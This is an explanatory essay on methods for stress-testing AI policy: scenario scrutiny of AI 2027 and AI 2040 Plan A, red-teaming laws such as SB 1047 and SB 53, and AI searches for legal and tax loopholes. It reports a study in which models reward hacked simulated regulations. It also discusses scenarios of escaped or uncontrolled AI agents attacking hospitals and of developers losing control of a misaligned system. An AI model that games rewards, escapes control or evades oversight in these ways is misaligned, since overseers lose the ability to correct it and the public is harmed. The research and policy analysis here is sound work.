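The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, calls the technique *scenario scrutiny*. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), the group asks anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given its constraints and what the others have done. If a company in the story ignores an easy way round a new rule, the writer has to let the company take it or explain why it doesn't.

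If the writer can't find any plausible story in which the proposal solves the problem, the proposal probably needs to change. Finding one is much weaker evidence that the proposal would work. The group compares the story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A blueprint helps the client reject unrealistic bids but isn't enough to win the contract.

Scenario planning, which Shell made famous, explores a range of possible futures so that an organisation can prepare for them. Scenario scrutiny tests a single plan to find where it fails. A ministry needs scenario planning when it is wondering what AI might do to jobs, and scenario scrutiny once it has drafted a retraining scheme.

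### Weaknesses that a story exposes

Sometimes the writer discovers that a proposal has almost no content. The group's example is a call for the democratic, multinational development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do a very wide range of tasks, as a person can. Few people would object, but the writer has to decide which countries take part, who controls the computers and what happens when members disagree. The group calls a proposal that doesn't answer such questions an "applause light", an appeal to values that nobody opposes.

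Other proposals depend on a bad analogy. For example, governments might plan to retrain the people whom AGI displaces because workers displaced by earlier machines found new kinds of jobs. But if AI does all office work, those people must move into manual jobs or jobs where customers want a human. The writer then has to say how many such jobs exist, and how soon AI researchers will automate the manual ones too. This example assumes very capable AI and fast adoption. In the slower future that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, retraining might work well.

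A popular goal can also have consequences that nobody has examined. Many AI strategies aim to beat China to AGI, but that goal doesn't settle what a government should do once it wins. The group quotes the writer Gwern, who asks how the winner would use a one-year lead. It could sabotage Chinese AI projects, lobby the United Nations to ban them, sell China a licence, or just enjoy the economic growth until China catches up.

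Optimistic assumptions are harder to notice because they often involve somebody failing to act. Someone drafting an AI safety treaty may forget that countries that would otherwise be racing will look for ways out of it. The group suggests challenging such assumptions with "what if" questions. What if a company's chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator? What if progress is slower than expected and China has time to build its own chip industry?

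A policy may also miss the main problem. The group illustrates this with its own *AI 2027*, a forecast of about 50 pages published in April 2025. In it, the fictional American company OpenBrain uses an AI system called Agent-4 to speed up its research fiftyfold, without knowing whether Agent-4 shares its goals. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it carries on, but it will lose its lead if it shuts the system down. A law that makes AI developers pay for the harm they cause might have prevented some risky product releases earlier, but it does little to resolve this dilemma.

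The group accepts that liability could help against other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI while the courts still function. For a modest policy like this, the group suggests finding a scenario where the policy matters, then asking how likely that scenario is and how far the writer had to distort the expected future to reach it.

### A pause that depended on missing technology

The group's best example of an inconsistency comes from its own drafting. In its next scenario, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had built a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. Neither country would trust the other to stop, so each would need a way to check. The group then realised that much of the checking technology its story relied on did not exist.

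The AI Futures Project revised its scenario to add an earlier crash programme, called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" after the American effort to develop COVID-19 vaccines. It reports that this also changed its current policy priorities. If a pause needs verification technology on the day the countries sign, someone has to start developing it years before, whether or not a pause looks likely.

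Adding a programme to a scenario is much easier than running one. The drafting exercise found a real gap, which remains open. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman examines the project's own later assessment of verification, which found that core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring had either not started or was not on track. The finished scenario nevertheless has the countries accounting for about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power within roughly three years.

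### AI 2040 and its critics

The project published the finished scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Superintelligence here means AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper.

Under the deal Kokotajlo described in an August interview with Lawfare, all new AI research and training would take place in data centres with inspectors from several countries, who would make sure the work was logged and published. Cheating would then be visible, and companies in other countries could catch up, so no government would have a monopoly. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's new data centres. To make this easy, America might build its centres in Mongolia and China might build its in Canada. The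 scenario compares this "Plan A" with racing ahead, slowing down slightly, sabotaging China's AI projects and shutting AI development down.

The story assumes that the American government follows the authors' advice. Friedman objects that a stress test can't assume the political change the policy depends on. China might want access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, but Washington would probably reject a deal on those terms. Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment.

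Assuming adoption is a fair way to test whether a policy would work, but it leaves open whether anyone would adopt it. By Friedman's account, Plan A's individual authors put its chance of adoption at 3 to 15 per cent, and their analysis gave such an agreement about a 48 per cent chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. Together these figures imply only a 2 to 8 per cent chance that the deal is adopted and survives ten years without serious impairment. After the attack on Hugging Face, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of adoption from 15 to 18 per cent.

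*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* focuses on what happens after the countries sign. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards AI that keeps learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents "bargain and threaten" until China agrees. The critic argues that countries make treaties to replace this kind of bargaining with a procedure, and that neither would leave its economy vulnerable to the other without one. The project replied that it had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better proposal, and still thinks the deal is an improvement on the present. That may be true, but the project's own question is "what happens next?", and its answer here depends on a phone call going well.

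Another critic, Tom Davidson, asks in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* what happens if the deal breaks down. Under Plan A, countries limit software progress but keep building computers, so the world has about 100 times as much AI computing power by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. Davidson cites the project's estimate that each tenfold increase would make a runaway takeoff, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, about five times faster. That would shorten a year-long takeoff to about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower guess of three times faster for each tenfold increase, which would still shorten it to less than a week by 2040. One commenter doubts that a year's progress could be compressed into a day, because some experiments take time however many computers are available.

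The plan's safeguard is the threat to destroy a cheat's data centres, and Davidson's greatest worry is that nobody would carry it out. If America cheated, China could destroy the American centres, but America would then destroy China's. To prevent a quick recovery, each would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy. The fear of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking would therefore protect the cheat. Davidson has found an actor who may not do what the plan requires, which is what the equilibrium question is meant to find. He remains sympathetic to the plan but leans towards limiting hardware first.

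Criticism has also made Kokotajlo reconsider the order of events. In the scenario, American regulation changes little before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic rules would probably have to come first, and that they would make the deal easier to reach.

Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects dozens of other responses. Many critics think superintelligence is not coming soon, and Mowshowitz agrees that anyone who believes this should oppose the plan. Others, including the technology writer Ramez Naam, think the plan's controls on computing would lead to authoritarian government, though that is not the plan's aim. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests a compromise in which both camps agree in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, and become more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur.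 Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that people would honour the agreement, since they have ignored earlier red lines.

### Testing against a set of scenarios

A policy that works in one scenario may fail in another, so some organisations write several. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight, which vary in how centralised AGI development is and in who gains power. In "Cold War 2", development is decentralised and America's rivals, especially China, grow stronger. In "The New '90s", it is centralised and the United States pulls ahead. In "The Corked Bottle", a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development. RAND wants policymakers to use the scenarios to start preparing. For example, export controls that protect America's lead in "The New '90s" might achieve little in "Cold War 2", where its rivals can already build AGI.

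*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the think tank CFG, builds five scenarios from two variables, the speed of progress and the concentration of development. Each scenario splits into two paths, so a tester can ask what would send the world down one path rather than the other.

In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain in more detail how they built their scenarios. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. About 30 people took part, including security officials, AI researchers and people from industry. The background paper used three uncertainties about the year 2030: how capable AI has become (five levels), whether people can reliably control it (yes or no), and whether one, two or many actors are at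 the frontier. This gives 30 combinations.

The organisers chose five futures. They preferred extreme ones, because these are harder to handle and governments tend to neglect them. They left out futures that stop at AGI, since they expected superintelligence to follow almost immediately. They included two futures in which people control a superintelligence because some companies and policymakers are counting on such control, though the organisers thought it highly unlikely. For each future they wrote down the assumptions, the effects on the economy and security, and possible policy responses, and they added a short narrative to some.

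The organisers picked the five futures for the risks they would reveal, so the presence of superintelligence in three of them doesn't mean it is 60 per cent likely. Testing the same policy in every future is also important. The report recommends encouraging widespread adoption of AI if progress stalls, but warns that very extensive adoption could make a country fragile if progress continues. The table below tests the incident office's main power, an order to take a model offline, in all five futures. The last column is an invented example, not a finding of the workshop.

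| Scenario for 2030 | Situation | What might happen to the order |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI is only slightly better than in 2026, and many companies have caught up with the leaders. | Users switch to another supplier or a downloaded model. |
| Precarious Precipice | AI does much skilled computer work, and most states and even large companies have their own models. | A hospital that can no longer work without the model has to close. |
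| Hypercompetition | Two or more actors each control a superintelligence. | The developer's government refuses, for fear of falling behind its rival. |
| Hyperpower | One actor controls the only superintelligence. | That actor ignores the office. |
| Rogue superintelligence | Nobody can control the superintelligence. | The developer tries to obey and can't. |

The office should worry most about the first row, because the office's power fails there even if AI barely improves further. It therefore shouldn't wait to see how fast AI improves before acting.

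### Limits of the method

People judge an event to be more likely when they can easily imagine it, which psychologists call the *simulation heuristic*. A detailed story is easy to imagine, but every added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent. The AI Futures Project considers fixing on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of its method. It recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds, and it writes scenarios with different starting conditions. Partly for this reason, superintelligence arrives by default in 2030 in its second story, later than in its first.

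A story follows one path, so it also hides how sure its writers are of each step. The project admits that nobody can gracefully write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability". Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that such scenarios blend predictions with wishes and that their detail creates a false sense of coherence. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* concedes the first point. Its writers wish they had handled the blending better, though they had published a separate list of assumptions. They reject the second point because, while drafting, they often had to drop ideas they liked that conflicted with other parts of the plan. Finding such conflicts is a good reason to write the story, but a consistent story can still be wrong about what China wants.

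Readers may also argue about the details and ignore the policy. The data centres in Canada and Mongolia drew a lot of comment, although Kokotajlo describes them as a crude backup for people who distrust remote kill switches. The project addresses this by putting supporting material in notes and giving busy policymakers a short list of the main ideas.

Leaders do not always follow their incentives. One reader of the project's essay pointed to President Trump's tariffs and shifting export controls, and suggested that a personal insult from Xi Jinping could change American policy without any change in either country's interests. The essay allows for actors who are ignorant or fail to coordinate, as long as the writer explains why. A tester can go further and write a second version of the scenario in which an important leader acts out of pride.

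As with assumption-based planning, most of the evidence that scenario scrutiny improves policies comes from the people who developed the method. An institution can run its own rough check by asking two people to write separate stories about the same policy. If they find completely different weaknesses, there are probably more to find.

### Writing a one-page test scenario

The project takes many months to write its scenarios, but says that even one page is better than nothing. The steps below use a rule the incident office might propose.

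1. State the policy and its purpose in a sentence or two. Developers must notify the office within 24 hours of discovering that a model has escaped their control, so that the office can help stop the attack.
2. Choose a date and describe what each actor wants and knows. On a Friday evening in March 2027, escaped AI agents break into a hospital's network. The hospital knows that somebody is attacking it. The developer doesn't know that its agents have escaped.
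3. Move the clock forward and keep asking what happens next, until the harm has stopped. The hospital loses its booking system on Saturday. The developer discovers the escape the following Friday and notifies the office on Saturday, within the deadline but a week too late to help.
4. At each step, ask what each actor could gain by doing something else. The developer's lawyers might tell staff not to call anything a "discovery" until an investigation is complete.
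5. Mark each step as a forecast or a hope, and underline the ones the policy can't do without. This policy needs the developer to notice the escape within hours. That is only a hope, because in July OpenAI took until a week after the attack had peaked.
6. Show the page to somebody who dislikes the policy, and ask which step they don't believe.
7. Change the policy and write the story again. If the office lets victims send notices too, it can hear from the hospital on Friday night. The new story should then begin with 1,000 notices arriving that evening, most of them false.

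## Attacking laws and policies to find their loopholes

Red-teaming a law means working out what someone with a motive to exploit it could lawfully do under its exact wording, whereas scenario scrutiny follows a policy through a chain of events. Companies already pay lawyers to look for loopholes in new laws, but drafters can do the same before a law passes, while the wording is still easy to change.

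Chilson (2024) is a lawyer and computer scientist who held a senior post at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. *Red Teaming AI Legislation* argues that laws may need red-teaming even more than AI systems do, because engineers can usually fix a model quickly, while changing a statute can take years. Chilson complains that many people who want companies to red-team their models had not red-teamed the laws they proposed.

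### How to red-team a rule

1. Choose an adversary with a motive. An evasive firm wants to escape the rule cheaply, and an ambitious prosecutor wants a famous win. A hostile official wants to stop the whole industry. A compliant auditor wants to satisfy the letter of the rule and keep the client.
2. Give the adversary only the text and its own legal powers. Leave out the explanatory notes, because an adversary doesn't care what the drafters meant.
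3. Ask for the most harmful move that is lawful, or that a lawyer could defend with a straight face. The tester writes it out clause by clause.
4. Have a second lawyer argue the other side. If winning the argument would take a long trial, count the move as a weakness anyway, since many people would settle first.
5. Redraft, then give the new text to a different adversary as well as the first one.

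The last step matters because a fix that stops one adversary often helps another. For example, the incident office's emergency orders are limited to 72 hours. A tester playing a hostile director would sign a new order each time the last one lapsed, without ever needing a judge's agreement. The drafters could forbid a second order on the same facts, but then a real danger could outlast the first order over a holiday weekend, and an evasive developer could wait for the order to lapse. A third draft might allow one renewal, and only if the court has not yet sat.

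The method borrows from public choice theory, a field of political economy that assumes officials respond to incentives like everyone else. Chilson's list of adversaries includes a disgruntled employee who misuses whistleblower protections and a company that uses the law to slow a competitor.

### A $400 million harm under a $500 million threshold

Chilson tried the method on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow a safety plan, and to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Chilson had opposed the bill from the start and thought the motives behind it deeply misguided.

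In Chilson's hypothetical case, set in 2030, a security company sends out a faulty update that stops millions of Californian computers from starting. A subcontractor's tool, which relied partly on a large AI model, should have caught the error. The outage causes $400 million in damage, and one woman suffers severe kidney damage when her home dialysis machine fails. The prosecutor pursues the model's developer, which is rich and well known, rather than the security company, which the bill doesn't cover, or the subcontractor, which has little money.

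The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage for two kinds of critical harm: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and conduct by a model, with limited human oversight, that would be a crime if a person did it. A prosecutor could use the bill's catch-all category for other grave harms of "comparable severity" by arguing that $400 million in damage is comparable to $500 million. The bill excluded harms from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute, so the prosecutor could argue that it did. The prosecutor could then use the size of the disaster as evidence that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

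The argument about severity is not strong. If a similar cost alone were enough, the legislature would not have needed to specify an attack or a crime in the other categories. But the bill did not define "severity", and a developer facing years of litigation might pay to settle. Chilson says the FTC settles most of its consumer protection cases. He cites its $5 billion settlement with Facebook over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data from about 50 million profiles. Facebook was already under an FTC order, so the agency could more easily allege procedural mistakes. Chilson thinks SB 1047 would have put every large developer in a similar position.

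The bill's supporters thought critics were misreading it. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called it a "light touch, basic safety bill" in an interview with Fortune (2024), and a commentary published by Brookings urged the governor to judge it by its text rather than by popular misrepresentations. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* pointed out that reasonable care is the ordinary standard in common law, so developers would not have to prove anything or prevent every harm. This is a good answer to concerns about how a court would probably rule, but Chilson worries mostly about what a prosecutor can do before any ruling.

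Chilson also tested the bill against a hostile official. An earlier draft required developers to certify a model's safety before training it, and an official could have claimed the power to reject the certificate. The final version required them only to "transmit" a safety plan. Chilson accepts that this is harder to abuse, though an official could still investigate the plan and perhaps ask a court to halt development during the investigation. Chilson also feared that officials could redefine which models the bill covered "without clear limits". They could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but the bill limited coverage to models that cost more than $100 million to train, or $10 million to adapt.

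Chilson paid less attention to firms that might evade the bill, though its wording gave them an argument for exemption. The bill covered a copy of a large model that someone had fine-tuned (trained further) with computing power below a certain limit, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, this excludes a copy fine-tuned for $1 million. A court might decide that the cost referred to the limit rather than the fine-tuning actually done, or that the original model had still enabled any harm. Even so, a tester playing the firm would have had good reason to ask for clearer wording. A team whose members all worry about overreach may miss gaps like this, so it also needs someone who worries about evasion.

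### What became of SB 1047

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so no court interpreted "comparable severity". In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. He did not cite vague wording as a reason for the veto.

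Exactly a year later California enacted SB 53, the reporting law that did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has no catch-all for comparable harms. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of three listed things. The prosecutor Chilson describes therefore could not use SB 53 against a software failure that caused $400 million in damage.

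The narrower wording leaves out some incidents that SB 1047 would have covered. That bill would have required reports of incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. The July attack would arguably have qualified.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack, calling it "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports claims under two broad and much older bodies of law, unfair competition and public nuisance. The state is seeking court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, but no court has ruled yet. OpenAI told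 CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

The suit supports Chilson's prediction that a prosecutor will look for a law to use after a frightening incident. But it weakens the case against SB 1047 in particular, because California's prosecutors already had broad standards to use against AI developers.

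### Legal zero-days

Human lawyers are expensive, which has limited how many people search a law for flaws. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, ask whether AI could do the searching. In computer security, a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Their legal version has to meet five conditions:

- It is a new discovery about how a law works, or how several laws interact.
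- It takes effect immediately, without a lawsuit or an official's decision.
- It comes from outside the legal system, so a disruptive new statute doesn't count.
- It seriously disrupts government or some other function of society.
- It takes weeks or months to put right.

Sadler and Sherburn's main example is Australia's dual citizenship crisis of 2017. The constitution had barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901, but some members were citizens of another country under that country's laws. They say the discovery forced out the deputy prime minister, threatened the government's majority and disrupted government for about 18 months. But the High Court had to rule on several of the politicians, including the deputy prime minister, so the case fits the second condition less well than they suggest.

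Volunteer lawyers wrote puzzles to test AI models by planting flaws in real laws. Each lawyer picked a familiar law, found a clause that much else depended on, and changed it in a way that looked sensible but caused a serious problem. In one puzzle, slightly narrower definitions permitted conduct that the act was supposed to ban. Each puzzle took 3 to 10 hours to write. The model received shortened versions of the original and altered laws, and had to find the serious problems as if it were reviewing a bill for the Australian government's drafting office. Another model graded its answer against the lawyer's.

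The best of six models, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 10 per cent, and the worst, o4-mini, scored 1.85 per cent. These scores are very imprecise, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for every model includes zero, and the top model's extends 13.5 points either side of its score. No lawyers took the test for comparison. Models got no credit for finding a real flaw that the lawyer hadn't planted.

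The models date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may do much better. Gemini 4 Carbon led Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) in November 2026 with 55.77 per cent, though the benchmark tests legal research, not finding flaws. On another recent benchmark, the AI data company micro1 found that every model was better at spotting a legal issue than at identifying the governing law or applying it. Law school exams are less informative. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did no better by some measures than o3 had a year earlier, but o3 was already earning A+ grades, so there was little room to improve.

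### Searching for tax loopholes

Tax law offers a more practical test, because tax authorities have already recorded many real schemes. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, assembled 36 known American schemes, spending at least nine hours of expert time on each. They gave OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and an expert graded the models' plans. Eleven of o1-preview's plans fully worked, as did seven of Claude 3.5's. One of o1-preview's plans appears to be entirely new.

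The models were much worse at rejecting bad plans. The researchers changed one step in each known scheme so that the scheme could not work, then asked the models whether it was still "viable", roughly meaning that a taxpayer could defend it well enough to avoid a penalty. No expert would have accepted any of the 36 altered schemes, but o3 accepted 12 and Claude 4 accepted 20. A tax authority that used these models to look for loopholes would therefore still need experts to check the results.

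### Seventy-two simulated rule systems

In those studies, the researchers explicitly asked for flaws or schemes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) instead investigated whether a model would find loopholes just because training rewarded it for good results. AI developers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

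The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two came from real regulations with loopholes that regulators, courts or companies later closed or proposed to close. The researchers removed those fixes. Another 20 systems had loopholes that they planted, and the last 20 moved the planted loopholes to invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

In each round, the model read the rules and the scoring system and wrote six plans. A second model worked out the outcome of each plan and scored the plan. Training then made high-scoring plans more likely. Whenever a loophole succeeded, the system wrote a new rule forbidding it and added that rule to the text for the next round. After ten rounds, the researchers compared the loopholes with the removed fixes.

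The trained model had found the loopholes behind 61 per cent of those fixes, and about 91 per cent of its strategies matched a known fix. Four other models found between 46 and 52 per cent. People checked 100 of the automated matches and agreed with 93.

Training explains less of the headline result than it first appears to. Without the training, the same model found 54 per cent of the loopholes when it wrote the same number of plans. In the invented worlds, it found 61 per cent without training and 52 per cent with it. However, a model trained only on the real regulations later beat one trained directly on the planted loopholes by more than 15 points at its best. The real loopholes were public, so the models may have read about them, but memory is less likely to explain the whole result because the models also found loopholes in the invented worlds.

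The safeguards did not work well. Models often refused when the researchers bluntly told them to hack a system, but almost never when the task was to get a high score. When the trained model reviewed its own loopholes, it flagged only 37 per cent as exploitative. Making the penalties in the scoring system 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. The best of several changes to training, tested on three of the real regulations, reduced the share of loopholes found from 70 to 57 per cent.

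Patches seem to have made loopholes less rewarding, since the highest scores over 100 rounds in five of the real systems mostly came early. But the model kept finding more loopholes, often by adapting the same basic trick to the wording of the new rule. Many patches had banned the visible behaviour without removing the incentive for it.

### What a simulation leaves out

In a real court, a judge may look at a law's purpose and reject a plan that follows its words, or may decide that two harmless-looking steps amount to a single forbidden one. Lawyers for the other side can also challenge the plan. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, a model instead applied fixed rules about what each action would cause, and nobody argued back. Liu and colleagues describe their results as evidence of a mechanism and do not claim to measure real economic damage.

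For the same reason, the 61 per cent figure measures only the share of known fixes that the model predicted. It is weak evidence about loopholes that nobody has noticed yet, and it isn't the chance that a new law has a loophole or that a loophole would survive in court.

Simulations can also underestimate the danger of a loophole. One that would fail in court can still be worth using if the case takes three years, or if nobody sues. Blair-Stanek and colleagues note that many viable tax schemes would fail in court, and that their users hope to avoid an audit. So testers should record, for each loophole, who would have to challenge it and how much harm it could do before the challenge succeeded.

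### Using the same search before a law passes

Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators use the technique on their own drafts. In a simulation of American drug-patent rules, the first patches followed the order of real reforms, a 2003 statute and then a 2013 Supreme Court decision. Later patches resembled proposals that Congress has not passed. This is one hand-picked example, and the model's training data may have included this history, but it shows what a drafting office could hope to gain from the technique.

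A drafting office doesn't need to train a model, since sampling without extra training found over half of the old loopholes. It could give several models the draft and the four adversary roles, collect a few hundred plans and remove the duplicates. Lawyers would then check the remaining plans, which is the expensive part. To judge how far to trust the search, the office could first plant ten flaws in an old statute, as the Australian lawyers did, and count how many the models find. It should also keep unfixed loopholes confidential. Blair-Stanek and colleagues shared all 36 tax schemes with American tax officials but published only five.

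A more ambitious approach is to translate the law into formal rules and have a program search for profitable sequences of actions. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) shows that this can work on an advanced tax example and describes a future in which the public tests every new law this way. The bottleneck is the translation, which even larger language models did not do well enough.

Lawyers can also look for loopholes without AI by working from a checklist. Liu and colleagues built their planted examples from ten types of loophole identified in earlier research, and the table applies each type to the incident office.

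| Type of loophole | How it might look at the incident office |
|---|---|
| Manipulating a count | Managers reward staff for closing reports, so staff split one incident into ten. |
| Reaching a state without fixing the problem | A developer passes one test to get an order lifted, then undoes the repair. |
| Choosing a label | A developer moves a risky model into a subsidiary small enough to be exempt. |
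| Good local results, bad overall results | Each analyst takes the easy cases, and the hard ones wait. |
| Conflicting rules | A developer reports to whichever of two regulators asks fewer questions. |
| Ambiguous terms | Lawyers decide that a hospital's booking system is not an "essential service". |
| Timing | A developer postpones its investigation until after a product launch. |
| Staying just under a threshold | A developer classifies every injury as slightly less than serious. |
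| Unobserved behaviour | A developer improves its paperwork and leaves the model alone. |
| Collusion | Two developers with the same fault agree to vouch for each other. |

### Precise rules, broad standards and faster repairs

Once a loophole is found, someone still has to decide how to close it. With a precise rule, companies know in advance what they must do, and prosecutors have little room to stretch it. But an evasive firm can stay just outside the rule, and the rule may not cover a harm that nobody predicted, as happened in July.

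A broad standard such as "reasonable care" is harder to evade, but people may learn what it means only after a lawsuit. LawAI, a legal research organisation, has argued for making AI developers pay for the harm they cause, whether or not the state can prove that their safety plans were inadequate. Developers would then have to ask what makes a system safe instead of which requirements they must meet. Liability works less well when a disaster costs more than the company owns.

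SB 53 has narrow anti-avoidance clauses. It counts affiliates' revenue as part of a company's total, so splitting the company up doesn't help it avoid the law. It also counts later training towards the computing threshold, which addresses some of the problems SB 1047 had with fine-tuned models. Finally, it requires courts to read the law liberally to achieve its purposes, though a court would struggle to justify ignoring a requirement of "death or bodily injury" on that basis. A general clause requiring officials to disregard any arrangement whose main purpose is to escape the rule would catch more avoidance schemes, but it would also give a hostile official more power.

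Legislators can also make the law easier to change. SB 1047 would have let an agency reset the computing thresholds by regulation, with a board's approval. SB 53 leaves changes to the legislature, but requires a state department to recommend any updates to three definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027. These definitions concern which models and developers the law covers. In AGORA's copy of the law, the list does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, which caused trouble in July. Faster amendment also won't help much if each change closes only the most recently exploited loophole.

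One sensible approach is to make a provision broad where mistakes do little harm and precise where they do a lot. An unnecessary report takes a developer an hour or two to write and the office some time to read, so the duty to report can be broad. Provisions for large fines or shutdown orders need clearer limits.

The incident office could apply this method to its 24-hour reporting rule, which developers can evade by delaying when they officially "discover" a problem. The new draft starts the 24 hours when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the problem. An ambitious prosecutor will argue that any anomaly in the logs should have alerted the developer, so the drafters set a small fine for honest late reports and a large one for deliberate concealment. An auditor eager to please the developer will certify that it has an alarm system without checking whether anyone responds to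 the alarms, so the next draft requires the auditor to trigger one without notice on a weekend night.

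## Designing and running a tabletop exercise

Attacking the text of a law shows what people could do under it, but not whether the officials who apply it would reach one another on a Saturday, agree about what was happening and decide in time. A tabletop exercise, played by those officials or by people who know their jobs, can at least show where they would get stuck.

RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the design in enough detail for others to copy most of it. In each two-hour run, the players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who recommend responses to the president. They first faced a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and that nobody could trace. A week later in the scenario, they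 learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

### The question and the kind of exercise

Elizabeth Bartels, co-director of RAND's Center for Gaming, defines a game as an event in which people make decisions in a contested setting and then experience the consequences. In an interview on the podcast Risk Calculus, Bartels advised organisers to begin with the information they want. This is almost always a decision, how people reached it, or how they reacted to what followed. Other questions usually need a different method. For example, organisers can learn how many reports the incident office's duty officer can read in an hour by timing the officer on a stack of reports.

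Bartels divides games that inform policy into four archetypes, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues also summarise. The last column below gives a question the incident office could use each archetype to answer.

| Archetype | Purpose | Design | Example question |
|---|---|---|---|
| System exploration | Find the parts of a problem and how they affect one another | Loose rules, with most of the play in conversation | Who would have to act in the first 48 hours of an AI attack on a hospital? |
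| Alternative conditions | See how decisions change when one condition changes | Several runs that differ only in that condition | Does the director decide sooner if victims can report as well as developers? |
| Innovation | Find options that depart from current practice | Freedom to propose things the office can't yet do | What could the office do about a model that nobody can switch off? |
| Evaluation | Road-test a proposed solution | Stricter rules, based on data where possible, and a standard of success | Would a deputy with power to sign get a decision made within 48 hours? |

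The rules are looser for system exploration because the organiser doesn't yet understand the problem, and a strict rulebook would only reproduce the organiser's assumptions. In an evaluation, the rules must be strict enough for a bad plan to fail. Even then, according to Bartels, success doesn't prove that the plan would work. The exercise is better at revealing unexpected harmful side effects.

RAND ran Robot Insurgency as a system exploration, to learn which issues the players would struggle to judge, which capabilities they would wish for, and which playbooks (plans prepared for a particular kind of emergency) they would need. These are broad questions. *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, published in War on the Rocks, says that broad questions tend to produce topics for further study, while focused ones more often produce specific hypotheses. An organiser who must soon choose between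 two draft rules would need a narrower question.

### Participants and roles

RAND sought 10 to 16 players for each run and asked them to do no preparation, so that busy people would come and RAND could repeat the exercise with different groups. In October 2025, Girven counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios in the wider series. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

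To find officials for Robot Insurgency, the team started with people whose current or last office worked on AI policy. It then added officials from agencies whose security duties AI might affect, and people recommended by invitees and RAND experts. The team mixed technical experts with nontechnical policymakers because a real crisis would involve both.

Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places: 2 of 14 in the first run, 3 of 13 in the second, 1 of 12 in the third and all 11 in the fourth. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest, and 9 of the 12 people in the third run were junior analysts. Only the fourth group therefore had experience close to that of a real committee, and the other three runs mostly show how analysts think officials would reason.

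This matters less for a list of issues than for a forecast of what the government would do, because a junior analyst may well spot a problem that a former deputy secretary misses. Points that came up in all four runs are also better supported, since the officials' group raised them too. But Smith and colleagues report some points from "one exercise" or "two exercises" without identifying which, so a reader can't tell whether they came from eleven officials or nine junior analysts. An organiser can avoid this by labelling each finding with the group that produced it.

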